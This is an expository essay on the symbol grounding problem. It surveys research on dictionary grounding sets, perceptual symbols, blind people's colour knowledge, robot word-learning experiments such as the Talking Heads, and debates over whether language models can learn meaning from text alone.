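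In an ordinary symbol system, replacing CUP with G47 throughout makes no difference, and nothing about either string ties it to cups. Harnad's system could also use a different word for horses, but how it uses its symbols depends partly on what horses and stripes look like. If someone rewired it so that the horse detector produced the word "stripes", it would misdescribe what was in front of it.

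### How many words would a learner have to ground?

If new words can inherit their grounding, a learner doesn't need direct experience of everything those words refer to. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad (2014), worked out how many words a person must learn in some other way before they can learn the rest from a dictionary.

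They treated a dictionary as a graph, with a point for each word and an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. If "apple" is defined as "round red fruit", arrows run to "apple" from "round", "red" and "fruit". If you already know a set of words *U*, you can learn a new word when every word in its definition is either in *U* or one you can learn from *U*. If you can learn every word in the dictionary this way, *U* is a *grounding set*. The smallest grounding sets are called *minimal grounding sets*.

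In the four-word dictionary in which KAV meant ZUM LIR, such a set needs only two words, one from each of the dictionary's two circles. KAV and LIR each appear in the other's definition, and so do ZUM and PEB. Suppose someone points at the ceiling and teaches you that KAV means "up". You look up LIR and find PEB KAV, but you don't know PEB, and its definition is just ZUM. You have to learn either PEB or ZUM as well. If you learn that ZUM means "opposite-of", you can work out that PEB means much the same, and then that LIR means the opposite of up.

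In general, if you know none of the words in a circle of definitions, you can't learn any of them from the dictionary alone. You can learn the whole dictionary if you know at least one word in every circle, because there will always be an unknown word whose definition uses only words you know. Mathematicians call a set of points that includes at least one from every circle in a graph a *feedback vertex set*. Finding the smallest one is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody has a method that is fast for every graph.

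Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues made the task easier by deleting words that no definition uses. Some of the remaining words had been used only to define the deleted ones, so the researchers deleted those too, and repeated this until there were no more to delete. They called the remaining words the *kernel*.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
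| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each case the smallest set contains less than 2% of the words. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are close to the minimum but may be slightly too high, even after several days of computation. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words. The graphs showed that the editors hadn't kept to this rule, although in principle a few hundred words would have been enough.

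These numbers depend on drastic simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, and they ignored grammar and small words such as "if" and "of". Their example of a definable word is "Schadenfreude", which means glee at another's misfortune, but their method would treat "misfortune at another's glee" as the same definition. A learner would therefore need to know some grammar as well as the few hundred words.

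Giving the list to a child would also be a mistake. Harnad points out that lexicographers write for adults who have already learned a great deal, and that children learn to sort many things before they can name them. A dictionary also has a vast number of different minimal sets, so no particular thousand words are the foundation of English.

The kinds of words in these sets are a more serious difficulty for Harnad's design. The kernel has a large *core* of words defined only by one another, surrounded by smaller groups that depend on it. In the four-word dictionary, ZUM and PEB are the core, because you can define them without KAV or LIR but not the other way round. Core words make up between 51% and 84% of the minimal sets in the table. They tend to be common words that people learn early, but they are less concrete than the kernel words around them, and the core words in the minimal sets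 are less concrete still. A later study of eight dictionaries, *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi, 2025), converted definitions into diagrams of their meaning and simplified the resulting graphs. The remaining concepts were also more abstract than average, and people learn them younger.

So the words that are most useful for defining others are often not ones you can teach by pointing. An opposite, for example, is harder to point at than a horse. Harnad could choose a larger set with more concrete words, since a learner doesn't have to start with the fewest words possible. But the graph shows only that some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, not that they must get it from the senses.

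### Are concepts made from perception?

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave the senses a larger role than Harnad did. Harnad's symbols are arbitrary names attached to perceptual representations. In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), Barsalou argued that human concepts are themselves built from perception.

On Barsalou's account, when you look at a cup and pick it up, your brain stores a partial record of the activity in the areas that handle sight, touch and movement. Attention selects what goes into the record, such as the handle or the weight. After many cups, these records form what he calls a *simulator*. When you think about a cup, you use the simulator to reactivate some of those areas, perhaps as they would respond to a cup on a hook or a cup full of tea. The simulation can be very sketchy and need not involve a conscious mental picture. He thought even the idea of truth could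 begin this way, when you simulate what someone has told you, compare it with what you see, and notice whether they match.

Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou tested one consequence of this theory in 2003. They asked people to confirm simple facts about objects, such as that a blender can be loud. People took longer to confirm this if they had just confirmed that cranberries can be tart than if they had just confirmed that leaves can rustle. This makes sense if they were simulating the tart taste and then had to switch to simulating a sound.

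In a 2008 critique, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that results like these might instead occur because activity spreads from an abstract concept to the sensory and motor areas associated with it. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody thinks they recognised it by salivating. Mahon and Caramazza also pointed to patients with brain damage who can no longer use familiar tools properly but can still name them. This suggests that people can keep a concept after losing some of the movements that go with it, though these patients had years of normal experience before their injury.

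Barsalou's theory is about how people think. Even if it is right, a machine may not need perceptual concepts, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. To show that a machine does need them, Barsalou would have to show that nothing else could do their job.

### What do people born blind know about colour?

People blind from birth offer a more direct test, because they use colour words without ever having seen a colour. John Locke thought a blind person might learn some facts about colours but would have no real understanding of them. Similarly, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think a dictionary can teach almost any word, but not words for new sensations, such as "ochre", which you have to experience for yourself.

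Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they were as good as the sighted participants at reasoning about why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two bananas to share a colour because they are the same natural kind, and two stop signs to share one because the colour has a purpose. Neither group expected this of two cars. Both groups also reasoned similarly about made-up objects that nobody could have told them about.

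This is nearly the reverse of what Locke predicted, since the blind participants were stronger on understanding than on isolated facts. Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). Twenty adults born blind largely agreed with sighted people about the size, shape and skin texture of animals, but not about their colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they simply remembered descriptions. Instead they seemed to work out an animal's appearance from its kind and where it lived. They could infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, but they could not infer in the same way that an elephant is grey.

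A person can refer to red, and have much of what we ordinarily count as understanding the word, without ever having seen the colour. If a woman blind from birth says that her car is red, she is talking about the car's colour, and she is wrong if it is blue. She can also draw sensible conclusions from what she has said. She still doesn't know what red looks like, and that may be a real gap in her understanding of "red".

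The evidence is much weaker support for the claim that a machine with no senses could understand words. People born blind can hear, touch and move, and they learn colour words from the people they live among. Harnad could say that they ground "red" indirectly, through other words grounded with their remaining senses. He would have to drop the exception for sensations, but he could keep the rest of his theory.

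### Could something think without any senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, a 2023 address to the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks although it has never had any senses. It might do mathematics, for example, or reflect on its own existence. In the eleventh century Avicenna had imagined a similar case, a man created in mid-air who could not see, hear or feel even his own limbs, and argued that this man would still know that he existed.

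If a pure thinker is possible, then a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. Chalmers didn't conclude from this that language models think. They might lack something else that thought requires.

Harnad would not accept the example. He holds that mathematical symbols have meaning only in the heads of people who have grounded their words, and that a machine that writes "2 + 2 = 4" is only following rules about the shapes of symbols. He could say that Chalmers has imagined a being that shuffles symbols and then described it as thinking. But this reply assumes that meaning must come from the senses, which is what Chalmers denies. It is also hard to see what sensory experience could supply the idea of a prime number with a million digits. We reach that idea by reasoning from simpler ones, and Harnad would need to show that the simplest of them, such as the idea of "one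 more", could come only from perception.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always lived in a vat, with a computer feeding it a virtual world, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains and vats, because it had never had contact with either. If Putnam is right, a pure thinker could think about numbers but not about horses, unless something other than senses connected it to horses. Chalmers's argument therefore removes a general objection to thought without senses, but it doesn't explain how a machine's word "cup" could be about cups.

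### Does a picture of a horse help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding also fails to explain how words can be about things in the world. It links a word to sensory and motor states inside the same system, but those states are representations too. Connecting the word "horse" to an inner picture of a horse doesn't explain how the word can be about horses, because we would still have to explain how the picture can be about them.

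Someone could reply that a picture, unlike a word, looks like what it represents. One answer is that the resemblance would then supply the meaning, not the link between the word and the picture. Resemblance is also a poor guide to what a picture is of. A photograph of one twin looks just like the other, but it is still a photograph of the first.

The brain-in-a-vat thought experiment shows that the problem is real. One robot could learn the word "horse" in a field, and another could learn it from a video game whose images are indistinguishable from real horses. Both could have exactly the same internal connections between the word, the icons and the feature detectors, and therefore the same sensorimotor grounding, even though only the first has encountered real horses.

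Harnad anticipated part of this objection. He said that icons no more "mean" objects than the image in a camera does. In his view, icons connect to horses through a causal chain from the animal to the senses and through the changes that past interactions with horses have made inside the system. He also wanted to test whether the finished system could sort and describe real objects as well as we can. So the objection is right about sensorimotor grounding alone, but Harnad's full proposal includes a connection with the world. He said the test could not guarantee that a robot that passed it would also be conscious of what it meant.

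The causal chain is not enough either, for the same reason as with the white cup under the red lamp. A donkey in the fog can set off the horse detector just as a horse can. Harnad needs something that makes the response to the horse correct and the response to the donkey a mistake, and the best candidate in his theory is the feedback that trained the detector. If a teacher gave that feedback, by saying "no, that's a donkey", then the standard seems to come from the teacher, who already knows what the words mean. Harnad's more recent example avoids this problem. A castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous, has to learn by trial and error which features go with the edible ones. Nobody else is there to point out mistakes, but eating the wrong mushroom will still make the castaway ill.

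In this case, whether an answer is right or wrong doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The castaway's eyes and hands matter because with them the castaway can act on a wrong answer, see the result and correct it. A camera that only recorded the mushrooms would not make this correction possible. But a system without a body might be corrected in some other way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models already are, and conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

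## What have machines that learn words by seeing and acting shown?

Harnad's castaway learned which mushrooms were safe by getting ill after eating the others. Researchers have built machines that learn words from their mistakes in a similar way. In 1999, the computer scientist Luc Steels and his colleagues ran an experiment called the Talking Heads, with pairs of steerable cameras in several cities, each pair facing a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. The software agents that controlled the cameras started with no words or categories and had to invent both to communicate which shape they were looking at.

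### How two robots come to share a word

Steels, Kaplan and colleagues describe the agents' "guessing game" in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*. One agent, the speaker, picks a shape and looks for a category that fits this shape and no other in view. Each agent measures every shape's colour, size, position and other features on scales, and a category is a range on one of these scales. For example, the lower half of the scale for horizontal position amounts to "left". If no category sets the shape apart, the agent makes a new one by dividing a range in two.

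The speaker says the word it associates most strongly with the category, or makes one up if it has none. The hearer then turns its camera towards the shape that best fits its own meaning for the word. If the shape is right, both agents raise the score of the association they used and lower the scores of its rivals. If it is wrong, they lower that association's score, the speaker points its camera at the right shape, and the hearer stores a guess about what the word meant.

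Suppose robots A and B play three rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, a new association starts at 0.5 and scores change by 0.1.

1. The board has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. A picks the square, makes a category for red, and calls it "wabado". B doesn't know the word, so the round fails and A points to the square. "Wabado" could mean red, square or left, and B guesses left.
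2. B is now the speaker, and there are two triangles on the right of the board, one red and one blue. B picks the red one. It has no word for red, so it makes up "bolima". A doesn't know this word, but when B points to the red triangle, A correctly guesses that it means red.
3. A has to pick out a red circle beside a green one. It has two words for red and uses "bolima", which has the higher score. B turns to the red circle, and the round succeeds.

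| Association | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "wabado" means red | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A: "bolima" means red | none | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B: "wabado" means left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: "bolima" means red | none | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The robots now agree about "bolima" but not about "wabado". They will discover this only when one of them uses "wabado" for something that is red but not on the left, or on the left but not red. In the real experiment, the same thing happened with the word "bozopite". Some agents used it for large shapes and others for wide ones, which rarely caused trouble because large shapes are usually wide. The difference became apparent with tall, narrow shapes, and the agents eventually settled on one meaning.

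Over four months, the agents played 400,000 games. The number of agents grew to just under 2,000, and they moved between cities when the system copied their software from one pair of cameras to another. They created 8,000 words, but the core vocabulary included only about 100 of them, for concepts such as up, left, green and large.

The agents depended heavily on pointing at first. When a camera went out of alignment, it pointed to the wrong shapes, and the false feedback destroyed the vocabulary the agents had built. In simulations with 20 agents, no shared language formed if pointing was very unreliable from the start, but a language that had already formed survived the same unreliability. Steels and colleagues also found that agents could not reach an efficient shared vocabulary just by keeping statistics on which words went with which meanings. The agents had to try words out and see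 whether the words worked.

### Learning words from people

Children learn words that already exist, and other researchers have built machines that do this too. Deb Roy, at MIT, tied words to what a robot could expect to see and feel if it acted. He connected the word "heavy", for example, to the effort of lifting something. Treating an object as a cup partly means expecting a hand to meet resistance when it closes around the object. If the hand closes on nothing, the robot has evidence that it was wrong.

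In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) described the work of Roy's group as probably the most impressive recent demonstration that a robot could learn to use words from examples. But he didn't think it solved the grounding problem, because people had carefully selected the examples and taken the words from a human language.

A later experiment removed some of this careful selection. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings showed ordinary life, in which adults often talk about things that are not in view. Like the vision-language models that match pictures with captions, the network learned to give similar vectors to video frames and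 utterances that occurred at the same time.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, and it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With new pictures of objects on a plain background, it was right only about 35% of the time. The science writer Anna Mao noted that it did poorly with objects in unfamiliar scenes.

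This is good evidence that a learner can connect many words to the right kinds of object by association alone. The network had no body and never acted on anything. But it benefited from the child's body, since the child had turned towards interesting things and adults had talked about them. It also had an advantage over the child because, as Scientific American reported, it worked with written language and so didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound.

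### Can a network learn a category from a description?

Harnad claimed that someone who could recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a description. In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested this idea with small neural networks. They called learning by trial and error "toil" and learning from a description "theft", because the learner takes a category that someone else has worked for.

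Ten networks, each with an artificial retina of 49 units, first learned to sort and name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. The researchers corrected them whenever they were wrong. They then taught the networks two new words without showing them any pictures. They presented "circle" and "square" together with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" together with "asymmetric". (This was an odd choice of words, since ellipses and rectangles are symmetrical too.)

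Finally, when shown only the pictures, the networks gave the right shape name 97% of the time and the right new word 92% of the time. Ten control networks had learned to sort the shapes but not to name them, so they couldn't connect the names in the descriptions to pictures. They chose the right new word only 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The researchers also tried the zebra example itself, along with an invented animal, the "sportoise", which is a turtle with spots. They report 83% correct answers, against 7% for the controls. But the 7% doesn't match the scores they list for each network. Averaging those scores gives the following results:

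| Animal | Networks that had learned the basic names | Control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 78% | 61% |
| Sportoise | 90% | 10% |

The zebra, Harnad's favourite example, is weak evidence because many of the controls may have output "zebra" for every animal. The sportoise is stronger evidence, because the controls nearly always got it wrong and the other networks nearly always got it right.

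Learning from others' calls, or "theft," can also be useful. In *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2002) simulated creatures that foraged for mushrooms. All of them learned by trial and error, or "toil," which mushrooms to eat and which to mark. Some then learned the same way to return to mushrooms that were both edible and worth marking, while others learned this from the calls of other foragers. The thieves correctly returned to 55 mushrooms and the toilers to 44. When the two groups competed, thieves made up the whole population in fewer than ten generations. But toilers won when mushrooms were scarce, because a forager that called out risked losing its meal.

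These foragers resemble Harnad's castaway, but they did not learn by getting ill. Instead, the program compared each action with the one the researchers had specified as correct and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

### Combining verbs and nouns

Most of these machines learned labels, but a language is more than a list of labels. In the Talking Heads experiment, "malewina" could mean something like "high up, far to the left and not very red", but no part of the word meant "left". Cangelosi later argued in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the relationships between symbols were the part of the problem most in need of research.

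The roboticist Jun Tani and his colleagues studied one such relationship in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024). They trained a neural network to control a simulated robot arm and to associate its movements with short verb-noun commands. They left some combinations out of the training, then tested whether the network could carry them out. The same kind of test would ask a robot that can handle "the red cup" and "the blue bowl" to find "the blue cup".

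The network did much better on the new combinations when it had trained on more varied tasks. A network can memorise a few commands whole, but this becomes harder as the number grows, and it helps to learn what "red" contributes to every command that contains it. The researchers also found that what the arm had learned to do affected how the network represented the commands, so what it learned about the verbs did not come from word patterns alone.

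In a follow-up, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), simulated robots learned commands such as "push red cube" by trying things out. They learned better when the program rewarded curiosity as well as success. Here, too, a greater variety of words and actions helped them carry out commands they had not practised. This is progress towards the systematicity many people expect of understanding, though the robots' world and language were tiny.

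### Has the problem been solved?

Steels thought his own experiments had solved the grounding problem, if it could ever be solved. He agreed with critics that earlier robots had got the meanings of their words from people. Shakey, a robot from around 1970, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach a pyramid, but only because its designers had worked out what "pyramid" meant and programmed it in.

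In Steels's later experiments, humanoid robots walked up to a table of colour samples and used them to play the guessing game. The robots made their own colour categories and words, and nobody gave them examples of correct usage. Their categories became more alike when they talked about the colours than when they only had to tell them apart. Steels judged the robots by their success in the game. They almost always succeeded, whereas robots with uncoordinated words would have succeeded only by chance.

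This shows that machines can develop a shared vocabulary for things in front of them without anyone deciding what each word will mean. Steels calls a word grounded if there is a method, such as a colour classifier, for deciding what it applies to, and by that definition his robots had grounded words. But this doesn't answer Searle, who would not have accepted that the definition captures understanding and could say that the robots were still following programs they didn't understand.

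In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued that a solution must meet a stricter standard, the "zero semantical commitment condition". The machine may have sensors, memory and ways of learning, but it must not start with any meanings built in, and nobody who already understands meanings may supply them later. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals and concluded that all of them failed. The networks that learned about circles and squares clearly fail this condition because the people who corrected them already knew which shapes were circles.

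### What did the designers of the Talking Heads put in?

Steels's robots are a harder case. The table separates what the agents worked out for themselves from what the researchers gave them.

| Part of the game | What the agents worked out | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Measurements of each shape | Which features to measure, and how to separate a shape from the background |
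| Categories | Where to divide each scale | The method of dividing it, and a preference for differences that stand out |
| Words | The words and their meanings | The ability to recognise each other's words perfectly |
| Goal | Nothing | Drawing the hearer's attention to a shape, and a script for taking turns |
| Success | Nothing | The rule that the two agents must settle on the same shape, and its effect on the scores |

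Members of the public could also teach the agents words through a website, which breaks the condition. But the experiment did not depend on this, since the agents could invent words without help.

Steels could defend the choice of features and learning methods, because Taddeo and Floridi allow a machine to have sensors and ways of learning. The goal and the measure of success are harder to defend. Taddeo and Floridi rejected another learning program partly because its programmer had set its goals and rewards, and the Talking Heads fail by the same standard. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, asks of Steels's robots, "'success' to whom?" A word has a meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use it, and in Steels's experiment the programmers decided what counted as right.

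But the agents did produce the meanings of particular words, even though the researchers supplied the standard of success that made mistakes possible. Although they made the agents cooperate, the researchers didn't choose whether "bozopite" would mean large or wide, and they had to watch the games to find out.

In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi tried to do without such a standard by proposing a robot made of two machines. When the first machine turns left, it enters a certain internal state. The second machine attaches a symbol to that state, whatever the purpose of the turn. Over many generations, the robots come to use the same symbol for the same state, because their environment gives more energy to those that do.

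Müller thinks this proposal faces a dilemma. If the robot has no goals, then nothing makes one use of a symbol better than another, and the robot is no different from a sunflower that turns towards the light. If the robot does have goals, the proposal breaks the condition. The appeal to energy doesn't avoid the problem, because in a simulation a programmer has to decide which behaviour gives the robot energy. Taddeo and Floridi had themselves criticised an earlier proposal for relying on a programmer's choice of which robots would survive.

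### Would an animal pass?

Animals are born with goals such as finding food and avoiding predators. Müller points out that a species might develop signals for things its members care about, but this would take many generations and depend on innate traits, which the condition seems to forbid. Human children would also fail the condition. The child with the head camera, for example, learned words from adults who already knew what those words meant.

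If no animal or child can meet the condition, it is useless as a test of whether a creature's words or signals mean anything. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that they were asking how meaning could arise where there was none before. That is a reasonable question, and an explanation that begins with people who already understand words does not answer it. On this reading, innate goals need not be a problem for animals, because natural selection, which involves no understanding, produced them.

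A robot's goals, by contrast, usually come from engineers who know exactly what they want. But suppose an engineer copied a rat's hunger into a robot, along with everything the rat does to find food. Unlike the rat, the robot would have got its goal from someone who understands what food is. The condition alone doesn't explain why this difference should make the robot's internal states any less about food.

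## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

The robots in the guessing game could see the shapes they were naming. A language model that learns only from text has to learn every word from other words, much like Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary. But the model has trillions of words to learn from, and people wrote most of them to say something about the world.

### What do word counts capture?

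Learning from text works because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) traces this idea, known as the *distributional hypothesis*, to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. This table uses invented counts of how often three words appear near three others in a small collection of text.

| Word | Near "water" | Near "weather" | Near "signed" | Vector |
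|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 6 | 0 | (8, 6, 0) |
| cold | 6 | 8 | 0 | (6, 8, 0) |
| treaty | 1 | 0 | 7 | (1, 0, 7) |

The vectors for "hot" and "cold" both have length 10, so the cosine of the angle between them is

(8 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 0 × 0) / (10 × 10) = 0.96

"Hot" and "cold" score 0.96, while "hot" and "treaty" score only about 0.11. The counts correctly group "hot" with "cold" and separate it from "treaty", although nobody programmed the concept of temperature into the computer. But two synonyms might also score 0.96, so the score alone may not show that "hot" and "cold" are opposites.

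With more columns, the table could record that "hot" often appears near "burn" and "steam", and "cold" near "shiver" and "ice". A program could then work out that hot water burns people and cold water makes them shiver. But if someone connected a temperature sensor to the computer, the program couldn't work out from the table whether a rising voltage meant "hot" or "cold", because the table would still contain only words.

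### Bender and Koller's argument

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a text file. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

in which each pair (*e*, *i*) matches an expression *e* with a communicative intent *i*, something a speaker can use *e* to convey. To understand *e* is to work out *i*.

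Listeners need more than the words to work out what a speaker means. One of Bender and Koller's examples is "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera." Even if you know that Napoleon was a French emperor, you also have to know about his portraits to realise that the photographer wanted the speaker to put a hand inside their coat.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey.
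2. The training data of a language model contains only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. So a model that learns only from such data cannot learn meaning.

The conclusion holds for any amount of text, but not for every neural network that handles language. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from captioned photographs, or from sentences that people have labelled to show which ones follow from which.

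To support premise 3, that form carries too little information, Bender and Koller imagine asking what a Java program will output of a model trained on every Java program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never shown a program running. They admit that this is unfair, but they think the unfairness proves their point, because anyone who knows what Java code means can say what it does, and this model has had no chance to learn that.

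They also reject the idea that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person played with them but not from a recording. However, television shows pictures along with the words, so these children had more than form. Their failure suggests that children need to interact with other people, which is different from needing a link between words and things. This need may also be specific to children, since the network that learned words from one child's head camera never interacted with anyone.

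### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller's main illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. One day the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

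The octopus does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it remembers that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A is satisfied, because she assumes that someone who writes English means something by it. Then a bear chases her, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will now give itself away, because useful advice requires it to connect the words to real sticks and bears.

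Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" With a more elaborate prompt, it suggested punching the bear and running to the store. It also completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They thought this sum was beyond any model that had learned only from text.

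The prediction about the sum was wrong. Larger models trained only to predict text could soon add three and five, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Chatbots are an imperfect test of what text alone can teach, because their developers also train them on people's ratings and often on images. But this extra data is small compared with the text, and it probably doesn't supply everything a model knows about bears.

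Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because people constantly come up with new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner doesn't have to memorise replies. By Schüle's figures, a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, far too many to store. A neural network instead learns a function that also gives probabilities for sequences it has never encountered.

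The story has another weakness. As Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson pointed out in 2021, most people don't know how to fight off a bear with sticks either, and we don't conclude that they can't understand English. Gubelmann adds a second pair of islanders, C and D, who are experts at fighting bears and talk about nothing else. If the octopus had listened to them long enough, it could have given A good advice without ever seeing a stick, because what it lacked was text on the right subject.

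This does not refute two parts of Bender and Koller's case. First, an octopus that had only read messages could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects without learning how the words relate to what it senses. Second, as Searle argued, even perfect advice would not show that the octopus meant anything by it, since A might be supplying all the meaning herself.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021, Bender and another group of colleagues gave the charge a memorable name in the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a language model usually picks its next word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A parrot can repeat words without knowing what they mean.

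Later that year, the chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) used the phrase slightly differently. The best models of the time wrote fluently but kept lapsing into incoherence, which suggested that they were "merely" parrots. The chapter still concluded that it might be premature to doubt that future models could understand language.

Van Duijn and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Incoherent answers were still common then but are now much rarer, so anyone who calls current models parrots has to argue that fluent text can be meaningless to the system that produces it.

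### How much could a perfect learner get from true statements?

Bender and Koller qualified their Java example in one respect. Programmers often write *unit tests*, short checks that their code does what it should. For example, "assert x == 3" checks that x has the value 3. Because programmers mostly write checks they expect to pass, a model that read enough of them might learn what the rest of the code does. But Bender and Koller argued that a developer would first have to build the model to recognise tests, which would give it some grounding in addition to the form.

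Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a perfect learner could get from such checks. Their learner can ask an "oracle" whether two expressions *e* and *e′* have the same value in a context *κ*, and the oracle never lies:

ℵ(*e*, *e′* | *κ*) = 1 if *e* and *e′* have the same value in *κ*, and 0 otherwise

After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must then use these representations to determine, without error, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

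Merrill and colleagues proved that meaning can be learned from text alone if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, using an oracle to check whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first match and represents the expression by that string's position in the order. "2+2" and "1+3" get the same number because the search stops at the same string for both.

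This doesn't always work when the value of an expression depends on its context, as it does for a variable in a program or for "she" in English. The proof uses a family of tiny languages, each with its own secret number *M*, which may be infinite. The function leq() is true if a number *n* written in the program is less than *M*. Suppose *M* is infinite and the learner asks whether leq() is true for various values of *n* up to 1,000. The answer is always yes, but it would also be yes if *M* were 1,001. The learner therefore produces the same representations in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong about *n* = 2,000. If it asks about more values, the same problem occurs at a larger number.

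The proof has less bearing on language models than it may seem to. The learner fails because no finite number of answers can rule out every possible *M*. A person with eyes and hands who could ask only the same questions would fail too, so a lack of senses isn't the cause. The problem also disappears if *n* has an upper limit. With a limit of a million, about twenty questions are enough, because each answer can halve the range in which *M* might lie. This definition of understanding allows no mistakes, but people who understand English make them. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they think a similar result probably holds there.

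The positive result is limited as well. A learner can correctly give "2+2" and "1+3" the same number without any idea what four is. If premise 1 is true, and meaning has to connect words with things outside language, then even the successful learner hasn't learned what these expressions mean.

### Does meaning lie in the relations between concepts?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill reject Premise 1, at least as a claim about reference. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that the octopus story assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to, and that many words don't. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning, but no such machine could exist. San Francisco has no king, but we can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio, a grand old part of the city.

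They think the same is true of many words for ordinary objects. You can probably picture a postage stamp, but a country could make its stamps out of glass or sell stamps that exist only online, and intelligent ants might use a scent. You would recognise all of these as stamps, even if the idea was new to you, because you know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" is mostly its *conceptual role*, its connections with concepts such as payment, letters and delivery.

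A language model could learn such connections from text. People's concepts shape what they write, so their writing contains clues about those concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Whether a model has succeeded depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and they argue that the fact that it was trained to predict words doesn't settle this.

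This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a word without a referent is meaningless, but Bender and Koller don't think that. They define meaning in terms of what speakers intend to convey, and they say that people's intentions can concern bank accounts or purely imaginary worlds, so "the king of San Francisco" can have meaning under their definition. Their disagreement with Piantadosi and Hill is about whether a learner can recover what people have in mind from what they write.

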